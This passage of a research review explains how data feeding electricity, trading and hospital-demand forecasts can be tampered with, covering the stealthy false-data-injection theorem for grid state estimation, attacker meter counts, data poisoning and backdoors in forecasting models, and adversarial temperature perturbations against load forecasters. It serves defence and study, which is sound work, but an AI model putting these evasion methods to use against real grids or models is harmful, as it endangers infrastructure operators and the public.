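# Tampering with the data behind energy, finance and public-health forecasts

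## How readings reach a forecast and where they can be altered

A forecasting service uses records of the recent past to estimate something in the future, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the next hour's share price or next week's hospital admissions. Meters, thermometers, stock exchanges and clinics produce these records, and networks and servers belonging to several owners carry and store them before a model uses them. A feed is a continuing supply of readings or records from a source to a forecasting service. Anyone who can change a feed can change the forecast without touching the model, and perhaps also change the decision based on it.

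Researchers have used proofs, laboratory attacks on forecasting models and simulated power grids to study such tampering. Natural experiments and a few recorded cases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. These kinds of research lead to different conclusions about how serious the threat is, partly because they place the attacker at different points along the data's path and stop measuring at different points.

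### A meter, a thermometer and tomorrow's load

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, describes the levels a reading passes through. The lowest level consists of field devices, such as a substation meter that measures the power flowing out to a town. The meter's readings go to a local controller, which in a substation is usually a remote terminal unit, a small computer that gathers readings from equipment on the site. The controller sends them to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which control-room operators use to monitor and control equipment remotely. A historian, a database for long runs of industrial measurements, keeps a copy, and another may go to the company's business network for analysis.

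The control room uses the reading for state estimation and for forecasting load, the total demand on the grid. In state estimation, the grid operator calculates the condition of the whole grid from many meters. The meters overlap, so a wrong reading is usually inconsistent with neighbouring ones. Operators therefore run a residual check, which raises an alarm when readings do not fit the estimate computed from them. False data injection means replacing measurements with chosen false ones, usually in a way that does not trigger this alarm.

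*Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020), a set of training slides by a meteorologist at PJM, the largest US grid operator, describes how PJM forecast electricity demand. Once an hour, an automated process collected new load measurements, weather measurements and forecasts, and estimates of the output of solar panels on the customers' side of the meter. It then ran neural networks and pattern-matching programs and passed the results to operators, who used their experience and judgement to adjust the forecasts for the current and next day.

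Thermometer readings reach PJM's load model by two routes. PJM takes in measured temperatures directly, and it also takes in weather forecasts, which are themselves built from measurements. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides weather forecasting into data collection, data assimilation, forecasting, analysis and dissemination. Data assimilation merges weather observations with an earlier short-range forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere. A false reading at this step is one among a great many, and the earlier forecast pulls the estimate back towards the expected value. A false reading that PJM takes in directly may be the only temperature the load model has for a city.

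In Anastasio's timetable, PJM posted the forecast at 10:15 in the morning, and the day-ahead market, in which generators sell the next day's power, closed at 11:00. At 2:15 in the afternoon, PJM used an updated forecast to run a further round of decisions about which plants to switch on, and it repeated the run at 6:00 if the inputs had changed. If someone catches a false reading at noon, it is too late to correct the forecast used in the day-ahead market, but PJM can still correct the later decisions about plants.

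The effect of changing a reading depends on where the attacker changes it. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (Hong, Lee and Shi, 2026) gives PJM's peak load as 150.4 gigawatts. If the meter at a substation carrying 50 megawatts reported double that, the total at the peak would rise by one part in 3,000, far less than ordinary forecast error. An attacker who can alter the total on the collecting server, or the temperature for a large city, can have a much larger effect on the forecast.

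Temperature affects the forecast so strongly because demand rises for heating below about 18°C and for cooling above it. When Hong and colleagues added weather data to their models, the average percentage error fell by 1.62 points for iTransformer but only 0.52 for PatchTST. They did not test tampering, but false weather data would probably do the most damage to the model that benefits most from accurate data. Their design also lets a user withhold the weather data without retraining, so an operator could keep forecasting while a weather feed was under suspicion.

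### A price, a news item and a case report

A trade price originates when an exchange matches a buyer with a seller. The exchange publishes the price, quantity and time. A data vendor or the trading firm's own equipment receives the message, converts it to a common format and stores it. A model then computes a prediction from the latest prices and often places orders without human involvement. A news item starts with a writer, passes through the servers of a news agency or website, and reaches a program that converts the text into input for a trading model, such as a score for good or bad news about a company. Someone can distort either kind of data at its source by making a trade only to move the price or by planting a story, much as they could distort a temperature reading by heating the thermometer. Every later message can still be an accurate copy of the original.

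A case report starts at a clinic, where a clinician enters a diagnosis or a laboratory returns a test result. The data therefore depend partly on which code a person chooses from a list. The clinic's record system sends the report to a health agency, whose server removes duplicates and counts cases by day and area. Forecasters use these counts to estimate how many beds hospitals will need. Because local counts are small, a few dozen false reports that would barely change a national total could double one county's figure for a day.

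All three paths have the same five places where someone can change data.

| Place | Electricity demand | Trading | Hospital demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Substation meter, thermometer | The trade itself, the writer of the story | Clinician's entry, laboratory test |
| Link | Substation to control room, station to weather service | Exchange or news agency to trading firm | Clinic to health agency |
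| Collecting server | SCADA server, weather service's database | Data vendor's server | Health agency's server |
| Training archive | Years of hourly load and weather | Price history, old news with scores | Counts from past seasons |
| Context data | The last days' load, similar past days | Latest prices and news text | The last weeks' counts, local notices |

Context data are the records or text given to a trained model when it makes a forecast. Forecasters used context data before language models existed. One of the PJM programs on Anastasio's list looked for past days with weather like the next day's, so an attacker who altered the record of a day three summers earlier could in principle have affected the forecast without any retraining.

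Context data matter most for a time-series foundation model, a large model trained on many kinds of numerical series and used to forecast new ones with little or no further training. Such a model gets all its information about a particular grid or hospital from the data sent with the request. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* that in energy forecasting these data often come from smart meters, SCADA streams and third-party feeds that the user only partly trusts.

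### How long the damage lasts

A man-in-the-middle is an attacker on the link between sender and receiver who can read and change what passes. An attacker who has taken over a collecting server has much the same power over everyone downstream. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or consults, in the training archive or in the stores that supply context data, so that its later outputs are wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, uses the word more narrowly. It reserves "poisoning" for the training stage and calls a change to the input of a finished predictive model "evasion". Because "man-in-the-middle" describes the attacker's position and "data poisoning" the effect, one attack can be both, as when a man-in-the-middle's false readings end up in the training archive.

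False values in a live feed drop out by themselves. The models that Hong and colleagues compared forecast from a sliding window:

ŷ(t+1 … t+W) = f( x(t−L+1 … t), z(t−L+1 … t) )

Here x is the hourly load, z holds calendar and weather data, W is the number of hours to forecast and L is the length of the window, 240 hours. A false value for hour s is therefore in the input of every forecast made from hour s to hour s + 239, so with this design it can affect forecasts for at most ten days. The effect ends sooner if someone corrects the record, and it fades sooner if the model gives most weight to the last few hours.

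False readings in the archive have no such limit, because training turns stored readings into the model's parameters. Their effect lasts until someone both cleans the archive and retrains the model. CISA warns that short-lived measurements such as voltages and temperatures may persist "statistically" in a model that learns from them. The agency is concerned about secrecy there, but false readings persist by the same mechanism. A man-in-the-middle attacker on a feed that also fills the archive can therefore distort forecasts twice with no further work, first while the false readings are in the window and again after the next retraining. The second effect may be very weak, since one false day would be less than a thousandth of the four years of data that Hong and colleagues used.

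Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, and many developers train language models on those copies. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, describes attackers who make false edits just before a copy is made. Editors may soon remove a false edit from the live page, but it remains in the copy. The guide cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. If the training data behind a commercial time-series foundation model turn out to be bad, a utility that rents the model would have to wait for the vendor to fix it because, as Ma and colleagues note, customers cannot retrain or modify it.

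A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data, and it appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. It can go unused for months while the model forecasts accurately. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the live input.

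### Authentic and false

Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. Authentication proves that a message came from the stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. A digital signature provides both. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, then attaches it to the message. The receiver runs a matching calculation, which fails if even one digit of a temperature reading has changed in transit.

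If someone warms a thermometer, as is suspected to have happened at a Paris airport, the instrument correctly measures the air around it and the station sends the reading with a valid signature, but the reading misrepresents the local temperature. The NSA makes the same distinction for published media, where signed information about origin is not enough by itself to decide whether the content is true. Checking accuracy requires a comparison with something outside the attacker's control, such as a neighbouring station. CISA advises operators to train staff to check the output of AI systems against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

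The comparison has to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Anastasio said PJM's daily routine included a backcast, a rerun of the load models with measured weather instead of forecast weather. This is a good way to tell whether a bad load forecast came from the weather forecast or the load model. But if the measured temperature is false, the backcast uses the same false value, and staff may blame the model.

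Signatures also do not detect an attacker who changes no values. If a man-in-the-middle holds back a clinic's reports for three days, every report still passes the signature check when it arrives, but in the meantime the forecast of hospital demand uses too low a count. Only a check on timing would reveal the delay.

### Faults, delays and revisions

Wrong data usually have ordinary causes rather than an attack. Anastasio lists storms, holidays, unseasonable temperatures, the change to and from daylight saving time, and errors in the weather forecast as causes of load forecast error. NSA also cites duplicates and changes of unit, such as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres. In health data, a patient seen on Monday may not enter the count until Thursday, so counts for the most recent days are nearly always too low, and forecasters learn to correct for this. Statistical offices revise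 economic figures for months after first publishing them, and exchanges cancel mistaken trades. Because published data can change legitimately, a difference between the old and new versions does not prove tampering. A record of who made each revision, and when, is more useful.

The NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift, the gradual change in the world that makes a model's training data out of date. Slow change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is weak guidance for forecasting feeds, because storms, broken sensors and changes of unit also cause abrupt changes, and a patient attacker can raise a reading by a tenth of a degree a week. A thermometer that is gradually losing calibration can produce the same numbers as a slow attack, so investigators often need access logs or an inspection of the instrument to tell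 the two apart.

Checks that engineers built to catch faults also stop crude attacks. A range test rejects a temperature of 90°C whatever its cause. But an attacker who knows the test can choose false values that pass it.

### Why many older protocols carry no authentication

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages between machines. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, a paper from the industrial standards organisation ODVA, says that many widely deployed protocols were not originally designed with cybersecurity as a primary objective. The reason is mostly historical. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains that industrial control systems began as isolated installations with their own specialised hardware, software and protocols. Anyone who could send a message was already inside the plant. Owners later connected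 these systems to company networks and the internet for convenience, but the machines still accepted every message as genuine.

NIST estimates that such equipment lasts 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computers, so a controller bought in 2012 may well still be running. Many older devices lack the memory or computing power for cryptography. Their owners also cannot restart them at will, because the process they control runs continuously and an outage must be planned days or weeks ahead. Plant operators put keeping the process safe and running ahead of the confidentiality and integrity of data, which come first in an office network, so they see a security measure that might block a valid message as a hazard.

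Secure versions of the main industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s. CISA interviewed operators to learn why so few use them and published the answers in February 2026. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some protective messages on a grid must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that older devices could not sign them in time. They also worried that an expired certificate, the electronic document that verifies a device's key, might cause a receiver to drop a safety message. A signature shows that nobody has changed a message, and a device can sign without encrypting. But many operators believed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

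As a result, attackers can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", according to the guidance quoted by MeriTalk. They need access to the industrial network first, and operators told CISA that they often preferred to spend money on dividing up and monitoring that network. This is reasonable as long as it keeps attackers out, but it doesn't protect data that travels outside the network, such as a third party's weather feed.

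Many hospitals still pass records between systems using HL7 version 2, a message format from the late 1980s that leaves authentication to the network carrying the messages.

### Four questions to ask of any study

Depending on the study, the attacker can change one meter, a whole feed, a share of the training archive or every number in the model's input. These are very different powers, and the last is the easiest to program. Many experiments use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to a model's input, calculated to produce a large error in its output. "Small" usually means that no single number changes much, but the attacker may still have to change thousands of numbers at once, in different places and under different owners.

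Studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box study, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues' definition adds the training data and architecture. In a black-box study, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. In a grey-box study, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and defend white-box attacks as tests against the worst case. Which kind of attack is realistic depends on how the forecaster runs the model. Ma and colleagues observe that a commercial model behind a paid interface permits only black-box attacks, whereas a utility that runs an open model on its own machines uses parameters that anyone can download.

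Real feeds go through range tests, comparisons with neighbouring instruments, residual checks and, at PJM, an operator's judgement. The result of an experiment without any of these checks is closer to an upper limit on the effect of tampering than to a prediction of it. When an experiment does include some, its result depends partly on whether the attacker knew about them.

The last question is whether the study measures forecast error or the harm from a decision. Load forecasters commonly report the mean absolute percentage error, the average of |y − ŷ| / y over all hours, times 100, where y is the true load and ŷ the forecast. A forecast 3% too high and one 3% too low both score 3, but the first means paying for plants that stand idle and the second leaves too few plants running. Hong and colleagues also report the extreme errors in each direction, which is more informative. They add that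 grid operators set their reserves, the spare capacity held ready, in proportion to the error they expect. A false forecast may therefore do almost no harm while its error stays within the usual range and a great deal beyond it, so doubling the average error in an experiment does not necessarily double the harm.

The weather study by Arif and colleagues shows why all four questions matter. Their diagram places the attacker at the collection of observations, but their calculations alter the starting state of an AI weather model called FourCastNet. That state is a grid of more than a million points for each variable, and in practice it is produced by data assimilation. Someone with a tampered weather station controls one observation, which has to get through assimilation first. The attacker in the study has full knowledge of the model. As a stand-in for a meteorologist's judgement, Arif and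 colleagues penalise changes that are physically implausible or abrupt. They measure how far the forecast moves. They mention false heat alarms and missed heatwaves as possible consequences, but none of their experiments includes anyone who has to decide whether to issue a warning.

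## Mathematical results on false readings that pass the checks

False readings are usually inconsistent with true readings nearby, and the residual check looks for that inconsistency. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that someone who knows the layout of a grid can choose false readings that are consistent with the rest and so pass the check. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra, and most later research on false data injection builds on it.

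### The model and the residual check

Engineers represent a grid as buses joined by lines. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. In an alternating-current grid the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, slightly earlier at some buses than at others. These differences in timing, expressed as angles, determine how much power flows along each line. Ordinary meters measure the power but not the angles, so the control centre has to calculate them. In the simplest model, each reading is a weighted sum of the angles plus an error:

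z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown angles and z lists the m meter readings. H is an m-by-n table, and each row shows how one reading depends on the unknown angles. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H. The last term, e, lists the meters' random errors.

There are more readings than unknowns, and because of the errors no x fits all of them. The operator therefore looks for the estimate x̂ whose implied readings, Hx̂, come closest to the actual ones. "Closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences, with accurate meters counting for more:

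x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged, and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse. W is a matrix whose diagonal holds, for each meter, 1 divided by the variance of that meter's error.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate leaves unexplained. The check raises an alarm when the length of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squares, exceeds a threshold τ:

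‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Operators set τ by how many false alarms they will tolerate. If meter errors follow a normal distribution and each difference is expressed in units of its meter's usual error, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m − n is the number of surplus readings. Without surplus readings, the estimate would fit every reading exactly, true or false, and the check could never raise an alarm.

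### A grid with three meters

Suppose there are two unknowns. Meter A reads one of them, meter B reads the other and meter C reads their sum, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The meters are equally accurate, and the true readings are 10, 20 and 30.

| Readings of A, B, C | Estimate of the two unknowns | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 (true) | 10, 20 | 0 |
| 10, 25, 30 | 8.33, 23.33 | 2.89 |
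| 10, 25, 35 | 10, 25 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 30 | 15, 15 | 0 |

When only B is false, least squares spreads the inconsistency over all three meters. Each reading differs from its fitted value by 1.67, so the residual is about 2.89. If the usual meter error is 1 and the operator accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.96 and the alarm goes off. But all three readings are off by the same amount, so the operator cannot tell which one is wrong. If the operator wrongly discards C, the two remaining readings fit the false estimate exactly.

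When B and C change together, to 25 and 35, the readings do not contradict each other. In the last row of the table, the attacker has moved 5 units from one unknown to the other, and the sum on meter C is still correct.

The general proof follows the same pattern. An attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, so the operator receives z + a. The formula for the estimate is linear, so the new estimate is x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa. Now suppose that a = Hc for some list c. The added term becomes (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c, which is simply c, and the new residual is

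(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, but the estimate has moved by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes. In the third row of the table, c is (0, 5) and Hc is (0, 5, 5). The argument does not depend on τ or the size of the meter errors, so a stricter threshold does not help. Power engineers had already developed methods for finding several related faulty readings, but according to Liu and colleagues, these all began with the same alarm.

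To stop the attack, the operator must secure enough meters against falsification to determine every unknown from those meters alone. Securing A and B works because their errors, c₁ and c₂, must then both be zero, which leaves nothing to inject. Securing A and C also works, because c₁ = 0 and c₁ + c₂ = 0 again force c = 0. Securing only C does not work, as the last row of the table shows.

### How many meters an attacker needs

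An extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), shows that on a grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find a set of false readings that passes the checks. Fewer than n honest meters remain, which is too few to determine the n unknowns. The largest grid in the paper's simulations has 1,122 meters and 300 unknowns, so the guarantee starts at 823 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to take over needs far fewer.

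The simulations used five standard IEEE test grids, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The four smaller ones represent parts of the American Midwest's grid in the early 1960s. Liu and colleagues assumed a meter on every bus and at both ends of every line.

When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, they could find some undetected error about six times in ten on the 300-bus grid, but only one time in ten on the 118-bus grid. When the attacker could choose the meters, four were enough on every grid, and an ordinary computer found them in about a tenth of a second or less. So few are needed because each reading depends only on nearby buses. If a bus is connected to the grid by a single line, changing its angle affects only four readings: the power entering that bus, the power entering its neighbour, and the readings at the two ends of the line.

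With four meters, the attacker could create an error but not choose it. On the 300-bus grid, which has 1,122 meters, the attacker needed 10 meters in most cases, and fewer than 40 in the worst case, to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown without changing the others. Choosing the errors in ten unknowns at once required between 55 and 140 meters.

These counts assume that the attacker has H. Liu and colleagues point out that H changes often because of planned maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The meters are mostly in substations with some physical protection, and the linear model becomes inaccurate on large grids. People as well as programs use the estimates, so an experienced operator may notice something odd. In the 2009 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues warned of possible "catastrophic impacts", but in the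 2011 version they concluded that the attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The theorem is the same in both, so the conclusion changed because they gave different weight to these practical obstacles.

### When the estimator is nonlinear

The linear model is called the DC model because its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. Many control centres use a fuller AC model, in which voltage levels are also unknown and sines and cosines connect the unknowns to the readings. Hx becomes a nonlinear function h(x), so the cancellation in the proof no longer works. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, note that a false set designed with the DC model is generally not hidden from an AC estimator. Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*,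 say that an AC estimator detects such a set once the injected error is too large.

The largest error that escapes detection depends on the software. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested this on real control-centre software running a virtual grid of 14 substations. They falsified the reading of one line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software accepted errors of up to 20 megawatts and rejected those above 30. They then used the DC model to calculate matching changes to six other readings, at five substations in all. With these changes, the residual check raised no alarm for errors of up to 150 megawatts, more than half the line's nominal flow. At 200 megawatts, the estimator found no solution.

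This is the best evidence that the theorem matters outside the linear model, but a control room would probably have noticed the larger errors through its contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. The number of warnings from this analysis rose from 2 with true readings to 10 at an error of 100 megawatts and 27 at 150. Teixeira and colleagues also entered the false values directly into the software's database and gave their attacker detailed knowledge of the network, so the test shows what happens after a break-in but not how hard it would be to break in.

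An attacker who uses the AC model can avoid the limit altogether by picking another physically possible state x′ and adding h(x′) − h(x) to the readings, which again leaves the residual unchanged. To do this, the attacker must know x, the actual state at that moment. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, consider AC attacks much harder because finding x requires practically all the live readings. Liang and colleagues weakened this objection by showing that an attacker can estimate the state of a small area from the meters in that area alone. But the area must have the right boundary, and the attacker must be able to read and change every meter inside it.

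*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) restates the AC result in geometric terms. The sets of readings that obey the laws of power flow form a curved surface in a space with one dimension per meter. The residual measures the distance from the received readings to this surface. False readings on the surface are at distance zero, however the attacker produced them, so no refinement of the distance test can detect them, and any remedy has to use other information.

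### Attackers who do not know the grid

An attacker who cannot easily obtain H may be able to use past readings instead. True readings always lie close to the set of possible values of Hx, so a long enough record of them reveals that set. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014), in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, simulated an attacker who learns the set from 1,000 past snapshots. They tested the resulting false readings against a nonlinear estimator on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids. The false readings caused errors in the estimate about as large as those caused by an attacker who knew H. On the 118-bus grid, the attacker needed to observe only about 2% of the sensors.

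The simulation made the attack easier by keeping the grid's layout the same for all 1,000 snapshots. Kim and colleagues say that control centres make an estimate every few minutes. At five-minute intervals, 1,000 snapshots take about three and a half days, and Liu and colleagues describe maintenance that changes the layout daily. However, Teixeira and colleagues proved for the linear model that a set of false readings still passes the checks when operating conditions or line properties change elsewhere, provided the changes do not affect the falsified flow readings. Their proof does not cover switching off a line. The attacker therefore needs current knowledge mainly of the area around the target, which is easier than keeping up with a whole grid but not trivial.

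Kim and colleagues also studied an attacker who controls too few meters to avoid the alarm. After an alarm, standard software removes the reading that fits worst and repeats the estimate until the rest agree. The attacker chooses false values that make untampered meters look faulty. In the three-meter example, this happens when the operator discards C. On the 118-bus grid, an attacker who controlled three readings made four genuine ones look suspect and shifted the estimate. The estimate left after an automatic clean-up can therefore be worse than the operator realises.

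Because these attackers learn by reading the data, Kim and colleagues recommend encryption as well as authentication. An eavesdropper can still learn from a signed but unencrypted feed how the grid's readings relate to one another, and could use that to falsify readings from any meters that lack signatures.

More recent work replaces the linear method with neural networks trained on past readings. Xiao and Weng show that a network may reproduce every true reading perfectly and still produce physically impossible readings when the attacker shifts its internal values, because training never constrained it there. They had to build the form of the power-flow equations into the network to keep its output near the surface of physically possible readings. Islam and Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, also object to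 studies that let the attacker rewrite every reading. An attacker with access to only some of the sensors has to match the untampered readings from the rest, so these studies can overstate what the attacker can achieve.

Readings invented by a neural network may also fit the grid model too closely. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to learn the expected value of each reading and omit the random error of a real meter. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) studies three such attacks and finds that they leave unusually small residuals. The usual check misses them because it flags only residuals that are too large, as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains. A second threshold for suspiciously small residuals could catch these forgeries.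 It would not catch the original attack of Liu and colleagues, which adds Hc to real readings and so keeps their real errors. The noise-deficiency study also does not consider attackers who know about the new test and could presumably add noise to evade it.

### Which meters to secure

Bi and Zhang credit Rakesh Bobba and colleagues with proving, in 2010, that securing a set of meters that determines all the unknowns is necessary and sufficient to prevent undetected attacks. If P is the set of secured meters and H_P the corresponding rows of H, an undetected attack must satisfy H_P c = 0. When the secured meters determine every unknown, the only solution is c = 0. Otherwise, a nonzero c also satisfies the equation, and an attacker who can alter all the remaining meters can use it.

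The smallest such set has as many meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred on a large grid. Bi and Zhang therefore asked how to protect only the most important buses. They proved that secured meters protect a chosen group of unknowns if and only if they determine that group, which is the same condition applied to part of the grid. Each angle is relative to a reference bus, so protecting one bus requires a chain of secured meters leading back to the reference. On a 57-bus grid with 80 meters, protecting a single bus took 8.8 meters on average, while protecting 49 of the 56 unknowns took only 51.8, because later buses can share the first one's chain.

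Finding the cheapest set of meters to secure for a chosen group of buses is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large grid. Bi and Zhang estimated that their exact method would need more than five days for a 300-bus grid. Their approximate method took less than two seconds and, with suitable settings, secured about one meter more than necessary on the 57-bus grid. It also works for the AC model if the attacker changes only the angles. If the attacker also changes voltage levels, it may still protect the chosen buses but no longer at the lowest cost.

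Adding meters is less effective than securing them. In Teixeira and colleagues' simulated grid, an attacker could falsify any one of about a third of the readings by changing only three or four meters in total. Installing every possible meter increased the number an attacker had to change, but every reading that had been open to attack remained so.

In these theorems, a "secured" reading contains no false addition of any kind, so a digital signature meets the condition only if nobody can interfere with the instrument before it signs. Bi and Zhang mention guards and video monitoring alongside tamper-proof communication. A budget that covers signatures for 56 meters may not cover all of these measures.

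### From the state of the grid to a forecast

The theorem concerns a single moment and includes no forecast or past demand, so it gives no bound on how wrong tomorrow's load forecast could be. However, state estimation calculates loads as well as line flows and generator outputs, according to Kundur's lecture slides *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*. If an operator stores these estimates as its record of demand, an undetected error c becomes a false load in the record, which a forecasting model may later use as a recent input or as training data.

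The effect on a forecast of total demand may be very small. In the DC model, lines lose no power, so generation always equals load. If the control centre knows the true output of its generators, false readings that pass the check can move load from one bus to another but cannot change the total. Liang and colleagues designed their attack to leave the system's total load unchanged. The data behind a forecast for the whole grid would then look normal, while forecasts could be too high for some substations and too low for others. To change the total without detection, the attacker would also have to falsify readings of generation or of flows to neighbouring grids, which other companies meter as well.

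Storing averages also protects the archive. If the estimator runs every five minutes and the archive stores hourly averages, one false snapshot contributes a twelfth of the hour's value. To have a larger effect, the attacker must keep the false readings consistent for hours while the real state of the grid changes.

A load forecast can also serve as a check on the estimate. Operators know roughly how much each bus should draw, and Liang and colleagues modelled this by limiting how far an attack could shift the load at any bus. Their attacker controlled every meter on an uncongested 24-bus grid and tried to change the flow on one line by more than 1%. None of the 38 attempts worked when the load shift was limited to 20%, but 12 did when the limit was 30%. The residual was the same in every case, so the protection came entirely from knowing the expected load.

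A patient attacker can weaken this protection, because a forecast that learns from false loads gradually shifts toward them. Hoque and colleagues found the same problem in a test that compares each new estimate with the recent trend. When false readings drifted slowly enough, the trend followed them and the test raised no alarm. A test based on the usual pattern of angles across the grid did better. On the 118-bus grid, with both tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the pattern test caught 48% of attacks that moved an angle by 0.02 degrees per step, and the trend test caught 14%. At 0.05 degrees per step, the pattern test caught all the attacks. However, the pattern test learns the usual pattern from untampered data, and false readings that follow that pattern can pass it.

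Most other inputs to a forecast have no equivalent of H. No physical law determines a city's temperature from a neighboring city's readings, or Tuesday's hospital admissions from Monday's. The theorem does not apply to other checks, such as a variance test on weather data or robust regression for training data. If a load model takes a city's temperature from a single thermometer, there is no surplus reading to check it against, so an attacker can change that temperature without calculating matching changes to other readings.

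## Experiments that alter the live inputs of electricity forecasts

Researchers usually test an attack on a forecasting model by training the model on public data, changing its inputs slightly and measuring how far the forecast moves. Adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to mislead the model, usually increase the error more than random noise of the same size. In the most extreme result so far, an adversarial perturbation raised the error almost ninefold, while noise had no visible effect.

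### Steep and shallow directions

Suppose a model forecasts load in megawatts from two temperatures, the latest reading a and the reading from three hours earlier b:

ŷ = 7,000 + 60a − 40b

An attacker can change each temperature by 1°C.

| Change to a | Change to b | Change in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +20 MW |
| −1 | −1 | −20 MW |
| +1 | −1 | +100 MW |
| −1 | +1 | −100 MW |

Random errors of 1°C produce each row equally often. Their effects average out to zero over time, and their typical size (root mean square) is 72 MW. An attacker picks the third row every time, where a goes up and b goes down, because that raises the forecast most, by 100 MW.

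With only two inputs, an attacker gains little by calculating the changes instead of making them at random. With n inputs, weights w₁ to wₙ and a limit of ε on each change, the largest possible effect is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), while the typical effect of random changes is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all the weights are the same size, the largest effect is √n times the typical one, or 10 times for a hundred inputs and 100 times for ten thousand.

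When the inputs to a neural network change slightly, its forecast changes almost linearly, with a slope for each input. A white-box attacker computes these slopes from the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can estimate them by requesting forecasts for slightly different inputs, or train a copy of the model and compute the slopes from that.

An accurate model's forecast can still change sharply when its inputs change in certain combinations. A model with weights of 10 and 10 would also add 20 MW when both temperatures rise by a degree. Temperatures three hours apart mostly rise and fall together, and as long as they do so in the training data, the two models are equally accurate. But the attack in the third row does not change the second model's forecast.

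### Load forecasts misled through temperature

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks to forecast Switzerland's hourly electricity load from past load, the calendar, and temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. Their attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, by at most 4°F (2.2°C). Utilities often get these forecasts from an outside service. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error of the load forecasts.

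| Network | True temperatures | Attack using a copy | Attack using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (recurrent, with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Changing the temperature input by 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. Swiss load in the study ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW, so the shift was 5 to 8% of demand, far more than a real warming of 1°F would plausibly cause. A companion paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), found that an attacker who queried the model did about as much damage as one who knew its parameters.

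Both of these black-box attackers had considerable advantages. The first trained the copy on the same data as the real model and knew which type of network to build. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less or different data could weaken this attack. The second had to be able to request forecasts for invented temperatures, which some commercial forecasting services may allow but a utility running its own model need not. The study also compares the attacks only with true temperatures, not with random errors of up to 4°F, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from calculating the errors rather than from their size alone.

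Load forecasts can also go wrong when data are missing. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) studies an attacker who withholds inputs instead of falsifying them. The forecasting network is piecewise linear, so an optimisation program can find the most damaging attack within a given limit on the attack's size.

### Wind and solar power

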